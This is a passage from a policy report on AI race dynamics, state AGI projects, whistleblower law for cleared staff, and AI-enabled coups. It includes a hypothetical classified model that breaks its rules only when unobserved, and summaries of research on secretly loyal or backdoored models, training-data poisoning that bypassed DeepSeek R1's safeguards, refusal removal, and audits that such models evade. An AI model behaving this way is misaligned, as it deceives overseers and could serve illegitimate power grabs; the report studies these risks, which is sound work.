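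The main analysis covered 338 people, but the researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the experiment should be repeated. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of framing, because every pair was playing a race. A direct test would give two groups the same game and describe it as a race to only one of them. Also, a setback in this game hurt only the player who caused it, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

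### Races against rivals who weren't running

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter that Leo Szilard had helped write. It warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt approved a serious American effort in October 1941. In June 1942 German leaders decided against one of their own, partly because they expected a bomb to arrive too late to affect the war. The Americans didn't know this and kept racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

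Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, learned in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb programme to beat, and resigned. Almost all his colleagues stayed, and the project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States then dropped the bombs on Japan.

Something similar happened with missiles after 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The US Air Force and the CIA predicted that the Soviets could have several hundred missiles within a few years, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning them out "like sausages". Army and Navy analysts were more sceptical but had little influence. In 1961 US intelligence revised its estimate to four Soviet missiles, compared with about forty American ones. The United States kept building anyway and had more than a thousand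 by 1965.

Soviet leaders wrongly assumed that the United States would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, even though President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. Partly because of this assumption, they secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979, anthrax from the programme escaped in Sverdlovsk.

The clearest sign that racing reduced safety comes from Hanford, where managers sharply cut emissions of radioactive iodine once the wartime hurry was over. But the physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere checked that risk in the middle of the race. The hurry seems to have weakened protections for farmers more than it weakened protections for everyone, including the people in charge.

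These examples show that governments kept racing after the evidence for a race had disappeared, but they don't prove that the AI race is imaginary. It was reasonable to fear a German bomb in 1939, because German scientists had discovered fission. Governments have also underestimated their rivals. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, and it took four years.

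Secrecy helped these errors last. Officials classified the 1961 missile estimate above top secret, so most of the people still arguing for more missiles could not read it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that hiding American capabilities might sometimes calm a rival, but this secrecy concealed evidence about the rival's capabilities and prevented Americans from correcting their mistake.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a state project

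Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* that June. In its fourth part, *The Project*, he predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He compares letting a start-up develop superintelligence to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

He believes superintelligence would transform military power so quickly that a lead of a few months could decide a war. He thinks private labs cannot stop Chinese spies from stealing their models, and would find it hard to slow down for safety while competing with each other. He also thinks a chief executive should not control something so powerful when elected governments have centuries of experience controlling armies. In his view, a single project with a clear lead could use part of that lead to solve safety problems. After winning,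 it could share the peaceful benefits with countries that agreed not to build their own superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner imagines the labs merging more or less voluntarily, rather than being seized by the government, and working for the Pentagon much as Boeing does. Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power. As of December 2026, none of this had happened, though his deadline has not passed.

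Using a lead to improve safety is sensible, and it resembles the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. But a rise in enmity can outweigh a larger lead. Suppose the leading lab has a lead of 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, which gives a safety level of 0.6. A merger raises the lead to 0.45. To win support for the merger, officials tell the public that a Chinese victory would be as bad as a disaster, and they come to believe it, which raises enmity to 1. The safety level falls to 0.45, even though the merger increased the lead as planned.

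Aschenbrenner himself describes such a dilemma. A project's safety measurements look ambiguous, and its leaders are considering a three-month delay. Then they receive intelligence that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He is "not confident" a government would handle this well, but thinks start-ups would do worse. He may be right about the start-ups. But his project's leaders, like American officials in the late 1950s, would have to rely on secret intelligence about a feared rival, and they would have much less time to find out whether it was wrong.

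### Would a single Western project slow the race?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) sees two "barely controlled" AI races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Merging the Western labs would largely end the race between companies, which could improve safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

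Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note, suggests that the benefit of merging labs might be smaller than it seems. Teams inside one project can still compete with each other, and regulation could slow several labs without merging them. Competition also helps, because labs examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. For example, OpenAI's admission about the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to search its own records. A single project would have no domestic competitor to prompt such a search.

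The effect on the race with China is harder to predict:

- **Reasons it might ease.** Pooling all the Western labs' computing power could give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause at a dangerous moment. Stronger security could also keep China from catching up by theft.
- **Reasons it might intensify.** China might merge its own labs, try harder to steal American models, or obstruct the project, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy could use up some of the lead. And a project that politicians had sold as the way to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause, however far ahead it was.

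Forethought guesses that the race with China would probably intensify and that merging the labs would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It stresses how uncertain these guesses are. A longer lead is useful only if someone is willing to give up part of it, so the political difficulty of pausing looks like the most serious objection.

A government could also build its own lab and leave the companies alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that "cautious public entry" can help in some circumstances. But the government would have to stay cautious even when its lab fell behind, and *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of technology races between states, suggests that caution is hardest then. A moderately hostile state that is behind holds back from using a risky technology until it catches up, but a very hostile one that is close behind may cut corners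 to get ahead.

### Who decided that it was a race?

The best-known official call for an American AGI race is the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve members approved the report. The recommendation spelled out two measures, neither of which concerned safety: multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, the highest priority under the rules that put defence orders ahead of others. Axios (2025) noted that neither the Trump administration nor Congress then planned to regulate AI much.

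People close to the industry had already made the argument. Aschenbrenner published his essays five months before the commission's report and launched an investment fund for AGI alongside them, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military. These interests don't make either man wrong, and officials in Washington were already worried about China. Congress had set up the commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affected national security. Officials seem to have added the industry's new argument to a concern they already had.

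By 2026 some lab leaders had become less attached to the idea of a race than officials were. In January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it, as Fudenberg and Koh report. In September Amodei called publicly for slower development, and Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon backed him. The Pentagon's January strategy, by contrast, had put speed ahead of alignment.

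The lab leaders have committed to less than their statements suggest. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each lab still gains as much from going faster.

State funding would probably make race framing harder to abandon, even if officials had borrowed it from companies. If China gave up on AGI, Anthropic would still have customers, but a programme that Congress created to beat China would lose its purpose. Its managers would therefore have a strong reason to read ambiguous intelligence as proof that the race was still on, and they might also control who saw that intelligence. This would matter less for a civilian programme that had to justify its budget by its work on medicine or climate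 science, because its funding would not depend on having a rival.

The founder of a conviction-funded lab may distrust a rival lab as much as a state distrusts a foreign enemy, so in the model, e can be as high between two founders as between two countries. A founder also has no intelligence service to check whether the rival is close, and may have to rely on rumours and what the rival chooses to announce.

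Unlike companies, governments can negotiate directly with the rival's government. They can also separate the people who assess the threat from the people who benefit from it. Before paying for a race, Congress could ask an agency with no stake in the programme to judge whether China was attempting the same thing, and make funding depend on a new judgement every year. A yearly review might have stopped the missile build-up after 1961 if the members of Congress who voted on the money had been allowed to read the estimate.

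## Can someone with a security clearance warn about AI risk?

Someone with a security clearance can lawfully report a dangerous AI system to certain officials, but can rarely go to court if those officials retaliate. Congress wrote the rules mainly to expose crime, waste and abuse of power, and a model that might escape its operators' control may not involve any of these.

Suppose Dana, an engineer at the NSA, tests a classified model that finds weaknesses in foreign networks. In 200 of her tests, the model has evidence that nobody is recording it. In 14 of those, it uses passwords that its instructions prohibit, which it never does when it can detect recording. Her managers have seen the results and still plan to connect the model to a live network in six weeks, which no law forbids.

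### Telling a supervisor

Dana would probably start with her own managers. In 2012 President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 19, which forbids agencies to punish intelligence staff for reporting wrongdoing to approved officials. Congress wrote the directive's protections into law in 2014 and added supervisors to the law's list of approved officials in 2022 (DeVine, 2024, *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*).

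The law protects Dana if she reasonably believes that her report shows lawbreaking, a broken rule, bad management, serious waste, misuse of power, or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A danger can qualify even if nobody has broken a law. Courts interpreting the same phrase for other federal employees ask how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how bad it would be. A report of a general fear that the model might escape one day would probably not qualify, however terrible the outcome, because it wouldn't show how likely the escape is or when it could happen. Dana's 14 tests and the six-week deadline make her case much stronger.

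Dana's managers could reply that this is a disagreement about acceptable risk, and the law doesn't protect policy disputes or quarrels with management. She might answer that they had broken an internal testing rule. But the NSA is part of the Pentagon, whose waiver board may already have exempted them from the rule.

Dana also has to be careful whom she tells. Asking a friend on another project for advice could break the need-to-know rule. Even someone who is allowed to see the results can be the wrong person to tell if they aren't on the law's approved list. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2024), a study of the FBI by Congress's audit agency, found that investigators closed 19 of 38 retaliation complaints between 2009 and 2013 at least partly because the employee had told the wrong person. In at least 14 of those cases, the employee had told someone in their own management. Congress changed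 the FBI's rules in 2016, and the share of complaints closed for this reason fell to about 4%.

### Going to the inspector general

Dana can also go to the NSA's inspector general, who investigates the agency from within. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, employees and contractors with an "urgent concern" can go from there to Congress. An urgent concern can be a serious or flagrant problem in an intelligence activity, even a lawful one, but again it can't be a difference of opinion about public policy.

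The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. If it is, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. The committees could therefore learn of Dana's tests within three weeks, half the time she has. Despite its name, the 1998 Act does not protect whistleblowers from retaliation. That protection came only with the 2012 directive and later laws.

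An inspector general who fears dismissal may be slower to call a complaint credible. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that President Trump has fired nearly 20 inspectors general. In autumn 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced changes to the Pentagon's complaint system and promised to end anonymous complaints. *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* (Newhouse, 2025) reports that lawmakers from both parties worried the administration's moves would discourage whistleblowers. An inspector general's staff may also know far more about fraud than about AI, and could have trouble judging whether 14 failures in 200 tests is alarming.

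Dana may not know that she has these rights, because the NSA often leaves them out of the nondisclosure agreements its staff sign. In August 2026 the agency's inspector general found that four of its five agreements did not mention whistleblower protections and that the fifth lacked the wording the law requires, according to findings quoted in Government Executive (2026). The Trump administration has proposed a standard nondisclosure agreement for employees across the government. Protect Democracy (2026) objects that this agreement would make employees censor themselves and hinder inspectors general and Congress.

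### Going to Congress

If the inspector general rejects Dana's complaint or describes it inaccurately, she can take it to the intelligence committees herself. She must first tell the head of her agency, through the inspector general, that she intends to do so, and then follow the agency head's instructions on how to protect classified information. The agency head can delay her by not sending any instructions.

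Section 306 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would limit this delay by no longer requiring whistleblowers to wait for the instructions if they didn't arrive within seven days. But the bill changes only two of the three laws that contain the waiting rule, the ones that cover complaints to the inspectors general of the CIA and of the whole intelligence community. The law that covers the NSA's own inspector general would not change, so whether Dana benefited would depend on which office she had gone to first. The committee approved the bill in May 2026 and published its report in August.

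Dana's protection also depends on which members of Congress she tells. The law protects intelligence staff who go to the intelligence committees or their members. If her senator isn't on the Senate committee, she has no such protection for telling that senator, even if the senator oversees the military's AI budget.

A 2019 complaint shows how an administration can block this route and how the route can still work. An intelligence employee reported that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The intelligence community's inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence did not send it to Congress, because White House lawyers thought executive privilege covered much of it. Government lawyers then argued that it was not an urgent concern. But the inspector general told the committees that a complaint existed,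 and after public pressure they received it in late September, about six weeks after the employee filed it, by which time Dana's model would have been online.

Congress responded in 2022 by giving inspectors general the sole power to decide which complaints count as urgent. The president can still dismiss inspectors general, and in 2020 Trump dismissed the one who had handled the Ukraine complaint.

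### Going to the press

None of these laws protects Dana if she gives classified test results to a journalist. The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to give national defence information to someone who isn't entitled to it, and each offence carries up to ten years in prison. Courts have not let leakers defend themselves by arguing that the public needed to know. In 2018 a court sentenced Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, to more than five years for giving *The Intercept* a report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems.

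Edward Snowden, who leaked details of NSA surveillance in 2013, was also a contractor. He said that official channels didn't protect contractors like him, and he was largely right about retaliation. The 1998 Act let contractors complain but didn't protect them from being punished for it, and the 2012 directive didn't mention them. Congress gave them specific protection only in 2018.

### Can a court save her clearance?

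The NSA can end Dana's career there without firing her, by suspending the clearance she needs to do her job. Since 2014 the law has forbidden agencies to do this in retaliation for a protected report, but it doesn't let her sue. The agency also wins if it shows that it would probably have made the same decision without the report.

After her agency's own review, she can ask for a panel of three inspectors general from elsewhere in government. The intelligence community's inspector general decides whether to convene one, and the panel has 270 days to reach a decision, according to ODNI's *What Are My IC Protections?* If the panel sides with her, her agency must consider its recommendation but doesn't have to follow it.

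Judges have mostly stayed out of such disputes since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* in 1988. Thomas Egan was a labourer at a submarine base who lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record. The Supreme Court ruled that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not second-guess that denial. The Court said that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that the executive branch should decide whom to trust with secrets.

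Lawyers disagree about how far *Egan* extends. On the broad reading, courts cannot hear any case that would require them to examine the reasons for a clearance decision. A federal appeals court took this view in 2000, when it refused to consider a State Department employee's claim that officials had suspended his clearance because he was a whistleblower. On the narrow reading, *Egan* only interpreted a civil service law. The Supreme Court said judges are reluctant to intervene "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which suggests Congress could let them do so.

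Courts have made some exceptions to *Egan*. A few months after that ruling, the Supreme Court let a fired CIA employee bring constitutional claims. In 2012 an appeals court said that an FBI employee could sue over colleagues knowingly passing false information about him to security officials. In December 2025 a judge stopped the Trump administration from summarily revoking the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented the 2019 whistleblower, though officials could still use the normal review process.

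These exceptions would help Dana if someone lied about her or violated her constitutional rights, but probably not if a security officer honestly decided that an engineer who kept objecting had become unreliable. Congress could let her challenge that decision in court, but it chose not to do so in its 2014 law.

### What happens to people who complain of retaliation

GAO has not published figures on retaliation against people who work on classified AI, but it has studied agencies where many staff hold clearances, including the FBI. The Justice Department offices that rule on FBI retaliation complaints closed 50 cases between 2018 and 2022. They dismissed 24 for not meeting basic requirements, without considering whether retaliation had occurred. They settled eight and ordered the FBI to take corrective action in four. The longest case took about six and a half years. The department also took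 seven years to update its regulations after Congress expanded FBI employees' rights in 2016.

At the Department of Homeland Security, investigators took more than three years to finish 39 of the 73 cases they opened and closed between 2018 and 2025, according to GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (September 2026). They found retaliation in 11. The Secretary is supposed to decide within 30 days whether to correct the retaliation, but missed the deadline every time, and six of the 11 employees were still waiting in May 2026. At the Pentagon, inspectors missed their deadlines in more than 83% of the civilian and contractor investigations they closed between 2013 and 2015, according to GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2017).

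Low success rates don't prove that agencies are getting away with retaliation, because some complaints are surely weak or mistaken. The delays are harder to excuse. AI developers release new models every few months, so Dana could still be waiting for a ruling on her case when the model she warned about is several generations out of date.

### If Dana worked somewhere else

Dana's rights depend as much on her employer as on what she found. Wherever she works, she can share classified details only with someone entitled to see them.

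| Who finds the danger | Whom they can tell | Can they go to court over retaliation? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence employee | Supervisors, inspectors general, the Director of National Intelligence, the intelligence committees | Generally no |
| Employee of an intelligence contractor | Much the same officials | Generally no |
| Member of the armed forces | Chain of command, inspectors general, any member of Congress | Generally no |
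| Civilian employee elsewhere in government | Supervisors, inspectors general, Congress | Yes, after a review board, but rarely over a clearance |
| Employee of an ordinary defence contractor | Company managers, inspectors general, any member of Congress | Yes, after an inspector general's inquiry |
| Safety employee at a private Californian lab | Managers, the state's attorney general, federal authorities | Yes |

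S. 874, a Senate bill from March 2025, would strengthen the rules for ordinary government contractors, for example by protecting people who refuse an order to break the law. That protection would not help Dana even if she worked for such a contractor, because nobody has ordered her to break the law.

Speaking up can be hard at a private lab too. In 2024 OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. It apologised and dropped the demand after the press found out. California's general whistleblower law was little help because it covers only reports of lawbreaking, as the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains.

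SB 53, California's frontier AI law, partly fills that gap. It bars developers from punishing safety staff for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that comes from a catastrophic risk, and from using contracts to silence them. Unlike most of the act, this clause has no revenue threshold, so it also protects staff at a Californian conviction-funded lab with no sales. But it covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a chip designer who came across the same results as Dana might not qualify.

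The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792), a bipartisan bill from May 2025, would protect AI workers across the country who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if their employer has broken no law. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, support the bill but think it would probably not cover fears about highly speculative future harms. It also would not protect people who go to the media. S. 1792, S. 874 and the 2027 intelligence bill will lapse if Congress has not passed them by 3 January 2027.

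Neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 would do much to protect people who do classified work. Both restrain employers, but neither lets an employee show secrets to an official who lacks clearance, and neither would clearly overcome *Egan* if the government withdrew someone's clearance. SB 53's clause might not cover the danger, since the act doesn't count lawful federal activity as a catastrophic risk. An engineer at a private lab who moved from a commercial model to a classified version of it could lose most of her protection without changing employer.

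### What earlier objectors achieved

In July 1945 Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American bomb programme, organised a petition in which he and about 70 other Manhattan Project scientists asked President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had publicly offered detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. They sent it through official channels. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it until 1 August, and Truman apparently never saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima five days later, though it might not have changed his mind. When Szilard tried to publish the petition after the war, the Army classified it.

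Joseph Rotblat resigned from the Manhattan Project because Germany was not building a bomb. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. His resignation therefore could not prompt them to ask whether they should leave too.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, later chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers. In 1949 they advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 a commission hearing board found him loyal but voted two to one against letting him keep his clearance, partly because his attitude to the hydrogen bomb had disturbed the majority. The commission agreed by four to one, but cited his character and his associations with communists instead. He had lied to security officers during the war, so the case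 was not purely about his advice. But other scientists could see that unwelcome advice might later count against them. In 2022 the Energy Secretary annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

AI researchers had more freedom to object in 2026. After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon became public, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies to keep the same limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 7 March Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over its Pentagon deal. She said publicly that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation.

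These protests did not stop the deals. OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms within days of announcing its contract, though criticism from outside the company may have mattered more than criticism from staff. The employees could object because they knew about the negotiations and roughly what each side wanted. If the government had classified the existence of the contracts, most of the people who signed the letter would not have known about them, and Kalinowski could not have explained her resignation.

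### The case for strict channels

A journalist who publishes a secret cannot take it back. Dana's full report would describe how the model breaks into networks and which safeguards it ignores, and a foreign intelligence agency would find both useful. Snowden exposed a surveillance programme that a court later ruled unlawful. But the House Intelligence Committee said in a 2016 report, which Snowden disputes, that most of the roughly 1.5 million documents he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. Even a well-meaning leaker may not be able to judge what every document would reveal to a foreign expert.

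Dana could also be wrong. Classified projects are divided into compartments, so another team might have fixed the fault without Dana knowing, or the "live network" might be an isolated copy. An inspector general can ask people Dana isn't allowed to speak to. If every engineer who disagreed with a decision felt free to publish, officials would probably show test results to fewer engineers, which would make faults harder to find.

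These are convincing reasons to keep technical details inside approved channels, but less convincing reasons to keep courts out of retaliation cases, since judges can already read classified evidence in private. Agencies also benefit when staff trust the official channels. DeVine points out that people who don't trust them may stay silent or take their secrets elsewhere. If an agency revoked Dana's clearance for using the approved route, her colleagues would learn not to use it.

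## Who could misuse an AI system that answers to one government or founder?

An engineer like Dana can warn Congress only because the NSA needs people to test its models. If obedient AI systems did the testing, nobody would be left to object. A leader who wants to break the law faces a similar obstacle, because officials and soldiers have to carry out the orders and some may refuse. An AI system that always does what its controller wants poses little risk of loss of control, but it could help that controller take power from everyone else.

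### How AI could make a coup easier

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a very small group, perhaps even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They worry about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects.

A government or founder with an obedient AI system could need fewer human helpers to carry out a coup. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Lawmakers got in anyway and voted against the decree within three hours. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon the following April, gave part of the credit for that vote to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly, which drones and AI agents built only to obey would not have done.

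No government can yet replace its army with AI, and government offices are only starting to change. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI at least several times a week, but using AI at work is far from being replaced by it. The AI labs have gone further. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people review about 50. Senior staff still make the big decisions, such as whether to release a model. The paper is mainly concerned with loss of control, but judging by its figures, a chief executive with a bad plan would also need fewer employees to go along with it.

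AI systems might also have hidden loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users knowing. A president who openly asked for an army of machines loyal to him personally would alarm people, but if the loyalty were hidden, the generals might adopt the machines before finding out. And if AI systems help to build their successors, one planted loyalty could spread to many later models.

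In July 2025 users found that xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is the closest known case to a secret loyalty in a frontier model, though it may have been an accident. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* notes that xAI said it had not intended this behavior. Banerjee and Aarne thought that models could not yet scheme for someone across many situations, but might be able to soon. Cruder tampering has already worked. In 2025 a single researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, which let users bypass the model's safeguards.

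Finally, a few people might have sole access to the strongest models, which could let them plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone trying to stop them. They could get this access without any plot, because developers use new models internally before releasing them. Their advantage would grow if the models sped up the lab's own research.

A plotter might not need all of this. A head of state who already commands an army might only need soldiers who cannot refuse orders. A founder without an army would probably need hidden loyalties in the government's systems, or much stronger AI than the government had.

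A commenter on the paper's LessWrong page adds that such a plotter would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotter would have to trust the AI with the coup and could not easily use other people to control it.

### What secrecy, military use and founder control change

| | Replacing people who might refuse | Planting a hidden loyalty | Keeping sole access |
|---|---|---|---|
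| State secrecy | Few people know which jobs AI has taken over | Outsiders cannot examine the model or its training data | Officials can hide the fact that a stronger model exists |
| Military use | AI takes over from soldiers, whose refusal matters most | The loyalty could reach weapons and command systems | Commanders get versions with fewer restrictions |
| Founder control | Staff can resign, but the lab needs fewer of them | Nobody can overrule the founder's instructions about training | The founder can keep the best model in-house |

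Secrecy also offers some protection. Guarded buildings, background checks and a rule that two people must approve any change would make it harder for a foreign spy or a lone engineer to tamper with a model. They would do much less to stop the head of the programme, who can choose both of the people who approve the change. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* therefore recommends that labs strictly control access to training, even for their executives.

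Military culture can also help prevent misuse. American officers swear to support the Constitution, and soldiers have a duty to disobey plainly illegal orders. But the Pentagon has asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates", and such a model cannot be relied on to reject plainly illegal orders as soldiers must.

### Is one state project safer than several private labs?

A plotter would need to corrupt fewer people in a single state project than across several labs. The project would also have one main model, which the government would probably use everywhere, so a hidden loyalty in that model could affect the army, the tax office and the police. However, several labs would have more leaders who might attempt a plot.

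Suppose the leader of any AI project has a 2% chance of attempting a coup, and that an attempt from inside a single state project would succeed half the time. The chance of a successful coup is then 1%. With five private labs, the chance that at least one leader tries is almost 10%. The five labs would be safer than the state project only if each attempt had less than about a one-in-ten chance of success. That is plausible if the labs have models of about equal strength, because the other four could help the government resist, but much less plausible if one lab is far ahead.

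The numbers are invented and leave out some protections that a state project has. An American president faces elections and a two-term limit, needs money from Congress and can lose in court. A founder who holds most of a company's votes can stay in charge for life. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. The decision may have been reasonable, but voters had no way to remove him over it.

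Supporters of a state project can also argue that governments already have a monopoly on force. The United States has had nuclear weapons for eighty years without a president using them to stay in office. On this view, AI would add little to the state's power over its citizens, but a founder with superintelligence would be a new and unaccountable rival to the state. Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for a government AGI project rests partly on the fear of such a founder.

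This argument is good when applied to the state as an institution, but weaker when applied to its leader. About 1.3 million people serve full-time in the American armed forces, and a president who wanted to turn them on Congress would have to persuade many of them. If AI did most of their work, the president would have to persuade far fewer people, even though the state's monopoly of force had not changed. A founder faces fewer legal limits than a president but starts much further from controlling a country. The most dangerous arrangement may be a mix of the two, in which a government runs its forces on one company's models and one person controls how that company trains them.

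### Who gets the best models now?

Under Executive Order 14409, the US government and developers already choose together which "trusted partners" get early access to covered frontier models. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order does not define a trusted partner, limit how long early access lasts or specify when anyone else may use the model. The White House and a few companies could therefore keep a model to themselves indefinitely.

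Just Security argues that both sides gain from this arrangement. Officials can reward allies and punish enemies, while the leading labs gain official approval and a barrier against smaller competitors. The law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the relevant agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. Just Security sees this advice as a sign of patronage, though a law firm would give similar advice about any new government scheme.

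So far, officials have not kept indefinite control in the best-known cases. Anthropic's restricted models were available again after nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely about two weeks after its limited launch. Just Security does not identify a company that officials favoured for political reasons. But the order gives them the opportunity, and because it sets no criteria for choosing partners, a company they left out would struggle to prove the decision was unfair. A few weeks' delay matters little for a chatbot, but it would matter much more if officials gave their allies a model that could break into most computer networks and withheld it from a state governor they disliked.

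### Can a model refuse an illegal order?

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law should limit AI agents' loyalty to the people they work for. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. The paper calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen" and warns that a government staffed largely by them would be much more prone to tyranny.

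They think the limit matters most in government because punishment after the event is weaker there. Officials are often immune from lawsuits, and a president can pardon people who commit federal crimes for him. In 2024 the Supreme Court also gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. An official might still fear prison or disgrace, but an AI agent has no such fear unless its developers build in a substitute.

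The proposal is compatible with what the Pentagon says it wants, because a law-following model would allow the "any lawful use" that Hegseth demanded and refuse only unlawful uses. The difficulty is deciding what is lawful. In February 2025, President Trump ordered the whole executive branch to follow his and the Attorney General's interpretations of the law. A South Korean military model bound by a similar rule would have had to treat Yoon's martial law decree as lawful during the few hours it was in force.

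*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that scholars discussed having models instead predict what a court would decide. That might have worked against Yoon, since the Constitutional Court ruled against him unanimously. It would work less well on questions that judges have never considered. The scholars also asked how strictly a model should obey the law, because people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits.

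Some developers have already given their models rules of this kind. Anthropic tells Claude, in the constitution it published in January 2026, not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But the constitution covers only general-access Claude models, and Anthropic allows for specialised models that don't fully follow it.

Whoever controls a model's weights can also remove its limits. FitzGerald and colleagues edited a military model so that it refused far fewer questions, and someone planning a coup could try the same technique to remove a model's refusal to break the law. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that before officials give AI agents government power, they should verify that the agents will obey the law even when told to break it. That check would be useful only if it covered the exact version in use and were repeated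 after every change.

### Can auditors find a hidden loyalty?

Auditors do best when a model does not hide what it is doing. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes three models that Anthropic trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it. Within two hours, a researcher working with an automated auditor correctly separated them from two harmless models. The automated auditor alone caught only one. It found clear evidence against the other two but lost it when summarising thousands of conversations.

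Auditing a model is harder when it has been trained to conceal its behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and trained them not to confess. One of the 14 behaviours was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator with ten guesses per model identified the hidden behaviour 35.5% of the time through ordinary conversation and 58% of the time with the best extra tool. On the hardest models to audit, its average success rate across all the tools was 22%. Tools for examining a model's internal activity sometimes helped, but they were less useful overall than better ways of prompting it.

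The most direct test comes from Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained small models to encourage violence or sabotage on behalf of one politician, but only when a user already held extreme views that would help that politician if acted on. The models did so in about 70% of suitable test conversations and in at most 1% of those about other politicians. Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of drawing out the secret without access to the models' internal workings:

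- **If auditors did not know whom the model served**, none of the techniques exposed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew what triggered it.
- **If they knew the politician's name**, the most successful technique exposed it in 17% of attempts.
- **If they knew both the name and the trigger**, an automated auditor could often produce the behaviour, but one small model with no planted loyalty also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations.

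An auditor could therefore accuse an innocent developer as well as miss a guilty one. The experiment used much weaker models than today's best. The loyalty was also so narrow that it did not always appear outside the kind of conversation used in training, though a skilled attacker could probably do better.

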